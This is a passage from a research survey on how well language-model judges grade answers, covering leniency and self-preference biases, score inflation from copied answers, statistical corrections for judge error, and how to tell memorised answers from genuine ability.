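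*Judging Against the Reference* replaced reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges often rejected answers that agreed with the replacement. On a set of science questions, random replacements reduced GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5 lost only about two points. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers chose replacements that matched a judge's own beliefs. The judges' own knowledge could override a match with the reference, so they were clearly doing more than comparing strings.

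However, a judge can miss an error when a wrong answer closely resembles the correct one. Thakur and colleagues asked for the five monarchs of the House of Tudor, and one wrong answer was "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which leaves out three of the numerals. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of answers that named a wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of incomplete answers like this one. Llama 3 70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%, respectively.

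Summaries provide a different kind of test, because two good summaries of one article can share few phrases. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 94,000 judgements from nine models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each judge saw an article with a human summary and a machine summary, in both orders, and picked the better one. The human summaries were all about 100 words long, and the machine summaries had the same target length. All the judges except the smallest preferred machine summaries more often when they overlapped less with the human ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if judges rewarded shared wording.

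To obtain pairs with more overlap, Fang and colleagues had models rephrase human summaries while keeping as many long phrases as possible, which comes close to copying them. The judges' preference for the machine version faded, and they increasingly chose whichever summary came first, or whichever came last. They neither favoured the copies nor penalised them, but the texts were nearly identical, so the judges had little basis for choosing between them. The tie is therefore not evidence that a judge will notice borrowing.

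### Predictable text

The judges' taste for machine-written summaries suggests that something other than shared wording attracts them, and one candidate is familiarity. Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a particular language model. The model reads the text token by token and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of N tokens:

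perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A text that the model predicts with complete certainty has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of machine-written news summaries with those of human experts. They grouped the summaries by rating and calculated the average perplexity of each group, using an older OpenAI model. These are the results for coherence:

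| Coherence rating | Average perplexity, rated by GPT-4 | Average perplexity, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

The experts also gave slightly better ratings to more predictable summaries, which is unsurprising because clear prose is easier to predict. GPT-4's ratings followed predictability much more closely. Unlike the experts' ratings, they also rose when the source article was more predictable, which has nothing to do with the quality of the summary.

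In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) studied why judges favour their own writing. GPT-4 judged pairs of chatbot replies that people had already compared. It agreed with the human choice 94.5% of the time when people preferred GPT-4's reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

Wataoka and colleagues couldn't calculate perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, for GPT-4, so they used other models to investigate why judges favour their own text. Most of the six judges in the main comparison tended to choose the less surprising reply, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, whether they had written one of the replies made little difference to this tendency. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same tendency in a later test. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favour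 their own text because it is predictable to them. If so, judges should also favour predictable text written by anyone else.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this explanation. In the study, judges from four model families compared answers by other models, never their own. Support for an answer was on average 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Same-family text was also easier to predict, with average log-probabilities equivalent to a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability caused that much of the bias, since predictable text may have other qualities that judges favor.

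Familiarity isn't the only cause of self-preference, either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts of similar perplexity, which should have removed the bias if familiarity fully explained it. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, self-preference still measured 1.48 on a coding test, where 1 means no bias. That is hard to attribute to familiarity, though a health test showed almost no bias, at 1.03.

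None of these studies had judges mark memorised passages, so applying their results to copied text is an inference. A model that has memorised a passage can predict nearly all of it, so the passage has very low perplexity for that model. Judges tend to favour texts with low perplexity, so a judge may favour a passage it has memorised.

Changing a few words of a copied text would barely raise its perplexity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge gives each of 100 tokens in a famous fable a probability of 0.95, for a perplexity of about 1.05. Replacing two of them with "magpie" and "jackal", each with a probability of 0.001, raises the perplexity to about 1.21. That is still far lower than the averages in Stureborg and colleagues' table, though values from different models aren't strictly comparable.

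Any preference the judge has for familiar text would depend on its own memory, which may differ from the tested model's. Aesop's fables probably appear many times in both models' training data, but a passage from an obscure web page may be familiar only to the model that copied it. Such a passage could be less predictable to the judge than ordinary machine-written prose, and a preference for familiar text would then count against the copy. Familiarity therefore explains the acceptance of famous texts better than that of obscure ones, whose source the judge is also least likely to recognize.

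The inference is also weak because Stureborg and colleagues studied ratings and Wataoka and colleagues studied choices between two replies, rather than verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". A small preference might decide a close comparison without changing such a verdict, particularly when the judge has a reference answer.

### The benefit of the doubt

Some judges also accept doubtful answers of every kind, which would include copied text. Thakur and colleagues estimated this leniency with a simple model in which a judge reaches the right verdict with some probability and otherwise marks the answer correct with a second probability, called its leniency bias. An impartial judge would have a bias of 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo's was 0.69 and Llama 3 70B's was 0.90, even though both reached the right verdict 87% of the time. Under these estimates, Llama 3 70B would accept about 12% of wrong answers and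 reject only about 1% of right ones. One small judge, JudgeLM 7B, had a bias of 0.19, so not all judges were lenient even in 2024.

Later studies found the same imbalance. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls it "agreeableness bias": judges recognise correct answers well and incorrect ones poorly. It reports that ordinary majority voting among several judges doesn't fix this. In *OSReward*, wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one across all judges and by about two to one among the strongest. Passing an incomplete task was the most common error of every judge tested. A small group of strict judges, including GPT-5.2 and a Claude Haiku model, caught more failures but also rejected more successes.

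Better models may be stricter on average. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents marked one another's answers, and those that received higher marks tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −0.685). But low marks aren't necessarily accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that stronger judges still showed two other biases, though they were less prone to them. Meaningless padding swayed the weakest judge in 55% of cases and the strongest in about 13%, and reversing the order of two answers changed 12% to 15% of the strongest judges' verdicts.

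A judge's strictness can also vary from one test to another. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the strict judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient. On MindEval, however, Gemini 3 Flash was one of the harshest. An evaluator who wants to know how readily a judge accepts copied text therefore has to test it on copied text from the task at hand.

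## How far can accepted copies lift a score above human judgement?

To turn a judge's acceptance rate on copies into an effect on the reported score, an evaluator needs two more numbers: how many of the answers are copies, and how many of those copies informed humans would pass. Write c for the share of answers that are copies, j for the share of copies that the judge accepts and h for the share that humans accept. Suppose that the judge and the humans pass the same share, r, of all the other answers. The judge's score is then c × j + (1 − c) × r and the human score is c × h + (1 − c) × r. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

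score inflation = c × (j − h)

In the earlier example of ten renamed fables among 100 answers, c is 0.1, j is 1 and h is 0, which gives the same ten points. Since j − h can't exceed 1, copying can't inflate a score by more than the share of copied answers. If only 2% of the answers are copies, even a judge that accepts every copy can inflate the score by at most two points.

Judges also make mistakes on ordinary answers, which adds a second term, (1 − c) times the difference between the judge's and the humans' acceptance rates on those answers. This term is negative when the judge is stricter than the humans, and it can then hide the inflation from copying.

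### A wrong winner

In this constructed case, systems A and B each give 200 answers. Thirty of A's answers are copies, and B never copies.

| Answers | Number | Judge accepts | Humans accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, copies | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| A, other answers | 170 | 85 | 85 |
| A, total | 200 | 112 (56%) | 88 (44%) |
| B, total | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |

The three copies that humans accept are among the 27 that the judge accepts, and the judge and humans agree on every answer that isn't a copy. The judge's score for A is therefore 0.15 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 12 points, higher than the human score. Humans put B six points ahead, so this inflation is more than enough to make A the winner. If the human scores and the acceptance rates on copies stayed the same, A would win whenever more than 7.5% of its answers were copies.

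The usual check on a judge, its rate of agreement with humans, would probably miss this. The judge and humans disagree on only 24 of A's answers, so they agree on 88% of A's answers and 94% across both systems. Evaluators often accept rates this high, but all 24 errors shift the score in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

In real tests, a judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections usually cancel in part. *REMem* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI agents, checked its judge against human marks on 100 answers from LoCoMo, a test of long conversations. The two agreed on 93. The judge wrongly accepted five answers with incomplete lists or mistakes about time and wrongly rejected two valid paraphrases, so its average was 74%, against the humans' 71%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that AI recommenders suggest exist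 in a catalogue. Its judge made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the measured rate by only four points.

A judge's score can also look accurate because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. If the judge in the constructed case had wrongly rejected 24 of A's 85 good answers as well, its score for A would have matched the human 44%, even though 48 of its 200 verdicts would have been wrong.

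*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites work by Brocai and Becker, who found that judges disagreed mostly over pairs of texts that were close in quality, which limits how much their disagreements affect rankings. Copying removes that protection if one system copies much more than another, because the errors then mostly affect one system. The paper also cites a proof that even a highly accurate judge can distort a ranking if it is biased. In its own chatbot comparisons, a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

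### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Statisticians have a standard way to correct for a test's known error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

It needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of answers that humans mark correct which the judge also accepts, and specificity is the share of answers that humans mark wrong which the judge also rejects. An evaluator estimates both from a calibration set, a sample of answers that humans and the judge have both marked. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge's raw score should be:

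raw score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts right answers that the judge accepts and the second counts false acceptances. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For system A, the judge accepts all 88 answers that humans accept, so its sensitivity is 1. It rejects 88 of the 112 that humans reject, so its specificity is 0.786. The estimate is (0.56 + 0.786 − 1) ÷ 0.786 = 44%, the same as the human score.

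The same equation shows that a judge with fixed error rates can inflate some scores and deflate others. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It overrates systems whose true accuracy is below 75%, because they produce many wrong answers that it can accept, and underrates those above 75%.

They also derived confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty from the calibration set. In one test they used human votes on six chatbots, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide, depending on the chatbot, which is too wide to separate two systems six points apart. A larger calibration set narrows them. In one of the paper's examples, about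 200 human-marked answers bring the interval below ten points, assuming practically unlimited judge verdicts.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator and its statistical properties. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the method to estimate how often different reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Researchers measured a model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs, then used both to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The paper lists as a limitation that this correction assumes the same error rates throughout.

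### Why one correction does not fit two systems

That assumption fails when a system copies text. In the constructed case, the judge accepts 24 of A's 27 wrong copies and none of A's 85 other wrong answers. Its specificity therefore depends on what share of a system's wrong answers are copies. The same judge with the same prompt has a specificity of 0.786 for A and 1 for B.

Suppose the evaluator has human marks only for A and uses A's error rates for both systems. B's raw score of 50% was already right, but the formula lowers it to (0.5 + 0.786 − 1) ÷ 0.786, or about 36%. The table compares this result with those from the other ways of choosing the error rates.

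| Error rates taken from | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56% | 50% |
| A's answers, used for both | 44% | 36% |
| Both systems' answers, pooled | 50% | 44% |
| Each system's own answers | 44% | 50% |

Pooling the human marks gives each system almost exactly the other's true score. Any shared correction keeps the wrong system ahead as long as the divisor is positive, because the formula subtracts the same number from both raw scores and divides both by the same number. Dividing by a number below 1 also widens the false lead, from 6 points to 7.6 with A's error rates.

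Lee and colleagues show that their method still works when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test. They assume that the judge treats right answers the same way in both sets, and wrong answers the same way in both, but they acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt might break this assumption. Copying might also break it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data, though it did not identify copying as the cause. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test, and two judges marked the answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models increased the false deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals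 excluded the true difference.

The size of the error depends on the formula's divisor, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between models before trusting a corrected comparison. That check would reveal the problem in the constructed case, where J is 0.79 for A and 1 for B, provided that humans had marked enough answers from each system. But passing the check doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison. In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied and the judges' J values didn't clearly differ, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

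Estimating separate error rates for each system solves the problem in theory, as the last row of the table shows, but it requires more human marking and can be very imprecise. In the biology comparison with Mistral Large, the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the average human mark on a sample of the same model's answers and refines it with the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at about 13 to 15 points.

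Lee and colleagues propose estimating error rates separately for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones, and then combining the corrected results. An evaluator who knew which answers were copies could make a more targeted correction by doing the same with copies and other answers. In the constructed case this gives the right total, but only because the numbers are exact. The judge accepts all of the right copies and 89% of the wrong ones, so J on copies is 0.11 and the formula multiplies any fluctuation in the acceptance rate by nine. If the judge accepted 28 of the next 30 copies instead of 27, the estimated share of correct copies would rise from 10% to 40%. If it accepted 26, the estimate would be −20%.

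In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero, which is impossible for a true rate. That catalogue had only three human labels of the kind needed to estimate specificity. For copies, it would be simpler and safer to have humans mark them directly than to correct a verdict that provides almost no information about them.

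All of these methods treat the human marks as correct, so they would not remove the inflation if the markers also missed the copying, as the first reviewers did in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*.

### No direct measurement so far

No published study appears to have had a judge and informed humans mark the same copied answers, whether the task was recalling an analogous story, writing an essay, giving a short answer or rewriting a text. The difference j − h in the formula is therefore unknown for copied answers, and so is the typical inflation. The overrating of search passages that contain the query can't be used to estimate it.

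Two studies of story analogies cover a similar subject, but they use multiple-choice tests like those described earlier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) had people and GPT-4 choose between two stories, with the correct one paraphrased in some versions. *StoryAnalogy* (2023) offered four candidates. People chose correctly 85.7% of the time, and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of that period, did so 37.1% of the time. Those results are old, and neither study asked a model to grade a story that merely repeated the source.

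Judgements of originality are closer to the case of copied text, because a copy isn't original. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) had experts and two model judges compare research questions for non-obviousness on 50 samples. The experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and the judges with each other 52%, but agreement between an expert and a judge fell as low as 22%. One judge preferred GPT-5.5's questions in 82% of comparisons and the other in 52%. The experts observed that many of the generated questions imitated the structure of a research gap without being very original. A judge that gives credit for this imitation might also give credit for a reworded passage, but imitating a structure is different from copying text, and the study didn't test copying.

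Model judges sometimes completely reverse experts' rankings. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge gave those reviews an Elo rating (a score calculated from wins and losses, as in chess) of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. *LitReview Arena* attributes this to the judge mistaking model-like fluency for quality. However, the same judge agreed moderately well with the experts on whether a review covered the expected literature.

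One experiment did tell judges that text was copied, but the copies were evidence for a claim, not answers to be marked. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked four models whether false claims were true. Without a supporting news report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. After a single report, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93%. When the prompt contained several identical reports and a note that they were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, so a capable judge can evidently use information about where text came from. With three copies, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "false" for 90% of the claims, although a claim isn't false just because the reports supporting it are reprints. When it was also allowed to answer "unsure", it did so every time, so its verdicts depended on the available options as well as the note.

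### Fifty points too high on a law exam

The largest gap between a model-based grader and human markers in this literature comes from a Polish exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment in a fictional case under the same time limit as human candidates. The official committee marked the drafts out of 100. GPT-4o then marked them with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

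| Model | Committee | Judge | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 51 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 60 points |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 77 points |

A pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors, so the committee failed all three drafts, while the judge's marks were well above the threshold. The judge also swapped the order of the top two, inflated the weakest draft's score most, and cut the gap between the best and the worst from 29 points to 5.

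The marks for language hardly differed, and most of the gap came from the law and the facts. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave all three drafts 0 out of 30 and the judge gave all three 28. The committee's objections included provisions that don't exist, real ones applied to the wrong point, court costs charged incorrectly and, in GPT-4.1's draft, a legal problem that wasn't in the case. None of these is a copying error. The committee members said that the drafts had looked convincing at first glance, which suggests that the judge's marks reflected a first impression that the experts revised on closer reading.

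Copying did play some part, however. The committee noted that Claude took its factual findings largely from the case description and that Bielik copied some of its findings from there too. Bielik also cited only provisions named in the description, so the committee had no legal reasoning to assess. Judgments normally restate some facts, so it isn't clear how many marks the models lost for copying.

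Three drafts and one judge, a model from 2024, can't establish how much judges usually inflate legal marks. The committee probably also knew that it was marking machine-written work, since the researchers took the exam after the human candidates and livestreamed it to staff. Judges have done much better in other comparisons. In *SoK*, a review of automatic graders for legal answers, Nagl (2026) reports that when GPT-5 had the professor's rubric, its marks on four American law exams correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93. But Nagl points out that marks can correlate perfectly even if every one is three points too high, so these figures don't rule out inflation.

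Nagl lists "copying the case" among the tricks that should not be able to raise a legal exam score. The Polish results can't show whether copying raised GPT-4o's marks, because neither the committee nor the judge scored the copied passages separately.

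## Does a copied answer show ability or memory?

A model can copy an answer whether or not it has the ability being tested, and a "correct" mark doesn't distinguish between the two cases. A correct answer is good evidence of an ability only if a model without that ability would probably have failed, but a model that has memorised the answer can pass without the ability.

A hypothetical example shows how much memorisation can weaken the evidence from a correct answer. Suppose a model that can prove a certain kind of theorem solves a test problem 90% of the time, and a model that can't solves it 10% of the time. An evaluator who initially considers the two equally likely should be 90% confident that the model has the ability after seeing a correct proof. Now suppose there is an even chance that the model has memorised a published proof and will recite it whatever its ability. The capable model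 then succeeds 95% of the time and the incapable one 55%, so the evaluator should be only 63% confident after seeing the same proof. If the model is certain to recite the proof, the evaluator's confidence should stay at 50%.

This memorisation confound differs from false acceptance, in which the verdict is wrong. The recited proof is valid, so the judge and a human grader both pass it, and score inflation is zero. The mistake is to then read the score as a measure of theorem-proving ability. Neither a better judge nor statistical corrections for a judge's errors can prevent this.

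Recalling an answer doesn't prove that a model is unable to work it out, either. A mathematician who knows a proof by heart may well be able to derive it. A trivia test is meant to measure recall of facts, so the only worry there is that the model remembers the test itself.

### Small models that learned the test by heart

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced the confound by training models directly on the public test questions of HELM-lite, a Stanford collection of ten tests. The models had fewer than 250 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In one version, a model trained on nine of the tests and then took all ten. The table compares BART, a 69-million-parameter model, with the best models on the public leaderboard in May 2025.

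| Test | Best on leaderboard | Small BART |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| WMT 2014 (translation, BLEU) | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| OpenBookQA (not in its training) | 97.2 | 0.0 |

BART beat the leaders on all nine tests it had trained on. The scores came from string comparisons such as exact match and BLEU, not a judge, but a judge or a human would have had no reason to mark most of these answers differently, because they were correct.

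OpenBookQA offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. To score zero, BART must have failed even to produce answers in the expected form, so this score reflects its very narrow training as well as its lack of knowledge. Some of the models were trained on the test data up to 100 times, which no developer would do by accident. The experiment shows that a model can get a top score with almost no ability, but leaves open how much memory contributes to the scores of ordinary models.

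### Changed, newer and unfamiliar questions

To tell ability from memory, an evaluator needs questions on which memory can't help. One way is to alter a familiar question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) did this with elementary-school problems in Chinese, changing a condition in each so slightly that the problem still looked like the classic version. Leading models of early 2025 lost more than 50% of their performance, and neither extra instructions nor worked examples fixed the problem. The study attributes the drop to models reciting the solution to the original. Some models may instead have taken the changed condition for a typing error, which would be a sensible guess in ordinary use. The study itself warns that a fix shouldn't make models too strict about typos.

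An alteration can also take away useful information. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-14B had to find the file responsible for a software bug. It succeeded on 62.3% of 300 problems with the original file names and on 42.0% after the researchers renamed the files. Part of that 20-point drop probably comes from losing a useful clue, since even a programmer who had never seen the project would look for a login bug in a file called "login". The model may also have remembered the original names from training.

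In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewrote each question as an entity, an attribute and any necessary context, to ask for the same knowledge in wording the model could not have memorised. They estimated that the models they tested relied on rote memory for 19.6% of the knowledge points.

They also found that three small models from 2023 did worse on the MMLU questions they had memorised, which doesn't fit the idea that memory raises scores. They counted a multiple-choice question as memorised if the model could reproduce its answer options exactly from the question alone. The models could do this for about 7% of MMLU, and their accuracy on those questions was 47.2% lower on average than on the rest. The memorised questions weren't especially hard, since most were missing from a later, harder selection of MMLU. The models may have done worse because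 a model can remember the four options without remembering which one is right. So evidence that a model has seen a question is weaker than evidence that it has memorised the answer.

Questions written after the model's training data ended don't need to be altered. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Li and Flanigan that language models do better on datasets released before their training cutoff than on later ones. But newer tests may be harder, so the gap is informative only if the old and new questions are otherwise alike.

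New material also provides a baseline. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) measured how often models correctly predicted runs of five tokens in software. On new repositories, the models averaged 47% for Java and 48% for Python, because code is repetitive enough to be partly predictable even when a model hasn't seen the program. A model called codegen-multi got 82% on Defects4J, a well-known collection of Java bugs, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation than it would seem without the baseline.

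The same logic applies to comparing a famous test with similar tasks from elsewhere. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public Python projects, each based on a bug report or feature request. The model must change the code so that it passes unit tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. No model grades the answers, but Epoch AI, a research institute, still rates the test's contamination risk as high.

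Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. Models reached at most 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on tasks from repositories outside the benchmark. In a second experiment, the models saw the issue and the current file and had to reproduce the function from the official solution. Up to 35% of five-token sequences matched the official function on SWE-bench, compared with up to 18% on other coding tests.

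The 53% shows that models can often guess the file without remembering it, perhaps because an issue mentions a module or an error message, so only the 23-point difference between that score and the 76% suggests memory. Even that difference has another possible explanation. The projects in SWE-bench are widely used, and a model may know their layout as an experienced contributor would, without remembering any particular bug. Reproducing the official function is better evidence of memory, because knowing the layout isn't enough to reproduce the function's wording. Both comparisons use the highest scores rather than averages, and Liang and colleagues conclude only that memorisation may account for part of the progress on the benchmark.

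*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests whether a model remembers a specific task. Human experts split an issue into pieces and reveal them to the model one at a time, from general to specific. After each round, they check whether the model has produced details of the task that the prompt hasn't yet included. A model that names the fix before the fault has been described has probably seen the task before. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the leading models and retracted SWE-bench Verified after finding that they reproduced official fixes exactly or almost exactly.

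### A twin that never saw the text

All these comparisons change the question, so there is always some doubt about whether the new questions are as hard as the originals. A counterfactual comparison avoids this by giving the same question to two models that differ only in whether they have seen the text. If the model that never saw the text gives the same answer, the other model didn't need the text to produce it.

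In the Hubble project, Wei and colleagues trained pairs of twin models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. One twin learned from ordinary English text, and the other from the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. The researchers randomly chose whether each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer of these options for smaller sets. Because the choice was random, they can attribute differences in recall to the number of copies rather than to some texts being easier to remember. For a given number of copies, the models recalled a text less well when the rest of the training data was larger. For a commercial model, though, a twin would cost about as much to train as the model itself.

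Meeus and colleagues used a substitute that required fewer resources: an earlier version of the same model served as the reference model. They took OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, before and after a stage of training that included a large collection of code. Each version received the first line of a function and the code before it, and had to write the rest. The later version reproduced 1.6% of 5,000 Python functions from one dataset near-verbatim, and the earlier version reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by the later version but not the earlier one, so an evaluator who looked at the later version alone would have overestimated the effect of that training stage more than threefold.

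The reference model may have matched some functions because they are so conventional that any good model would write them the same way. It may have matched others because it had also memorised them, from earlier training data that contained them in nearly the same form. The 0.5% therefore measures the memorisation added by the last stage of training, and the total could be higher.

The same study also tested for "functional memorisation", in which a model reproduces the logic of a function in different code. The researchers kept only functions with distinctive logic, then had an AI coding agent run the original and the model's version on about ten inputs each. They counted a function as functionally memorised if at least 80% of the results matched, the wording differed and the reference model did not do the same. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities.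 The later version of the model wrote completely restructured code that returned the same results on 80% of inputs, while the earlier version's code matched on none.

The 32-billion-parameter model had functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the programming language. Comparing the text missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour matched. A human marker would probably miss them too and see an original solution that works.

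Model judges did better than text comparison when they were given both pieces of code. The best one found 68% of the functional matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions. Because only about 2% of the functions were real matches, roughly four in ten of its flags would have been wrong. In an ordinary test, the judge wouldn't have the original function to compare with.

Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the later of their two versions had trained on much more than the functions in the study and may have become a better programmer. Greater skill could explain a match on a standard algorithm, but hardly one on arbitrary values for a list of cities.

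### What verbatim output proves

A model can complete a passage word for word even if that exact passage was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document. In about 152,000 cases, it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of them.

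This was mostly because the deleted passages had near-duplicates in the data. Liu and colleagues found one that the filter had missed for every surviving sequence they looked up. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on a smaller model, reported that many memorised passages were software licences and other standard wording, which exists in many slightly different versions. When Liu and colleagues deleted everything that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, the share fell to about 1%. The remaining sequences were largely predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

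Liu and colleagues then showed that someone could exploit the gap. They produced up to 2,000 garbled versions of a recent text, some with every second token replaced at random, and trained existing models on them. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then recite the original, although no version contained more than fragments of it. They conclude that shared n-grams are a poor definition of what was in the training data. A developer's assurance that no test question overlaps with the training data therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

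Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object on different grounds. A model can produce the right sum of two numbers without having seen that sum, and it can write "cat" a thousand times if someone asks it to. They argue that producing a text therefore isn't proof of having memorised it. Their alternative measures how much better a model predicts a text than a reference model does, where the reference model stands for what anyone could predict from general knowledge of language:

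memorised bits = log₂(the larger of the two models' probabilities) − log₂(reference model's probability)

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻¹⁰, the tested model has memorised 50 bits of it. If both give it 2⁻¹⁰, the result is zero, even if the tested model can recite the sentence fluently.

Morris and colleagues also trained small models on sets of carefully deduplicated 64-token passages. When the set was very small, the models could complete every passage from its first half. As the set grew, their success rate fell until it almost equalled the rate on passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues attribute all the remaining successes to general prediction. This result applies poorly to Aesop's fables or popular exam questions, because the experiment removed the repetition typical of famous texts.

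Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, reply that verbatim output can be sound evidence, provided that researchers compare it with the right baseline. They call this a matched comparison. The researcher measures how probable the suspected passage is for the model, then does the same for passages of the same kind and length that the model can't have seen. If the suspected passage is far more probable than those controls, general predictability can't explain it. A simple formula gives the strength of the evidence:

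p = (1 + number of controls at least as probable as the passage) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

If the model assigns the suspected passage a higher probability than any of 99 controls, p is 0.01. A passage that was new to the model and otherwise comparable to the controls would rank first 1% of the time.

They applied the method to OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from later entries. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it exactly.

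| Length to reproduce | Text from the training data | False-positive floor from unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At ten tokens, the model completed text it couldn't have memorised at about a quarter of the apparent memorisation rate. At 50 tokens, it completed almost none of this text, and the single match was older text that had been included in the controls by mistake. Long verbatim passages are therefore much better evidence of memorisation than short ones, though they are rarer.

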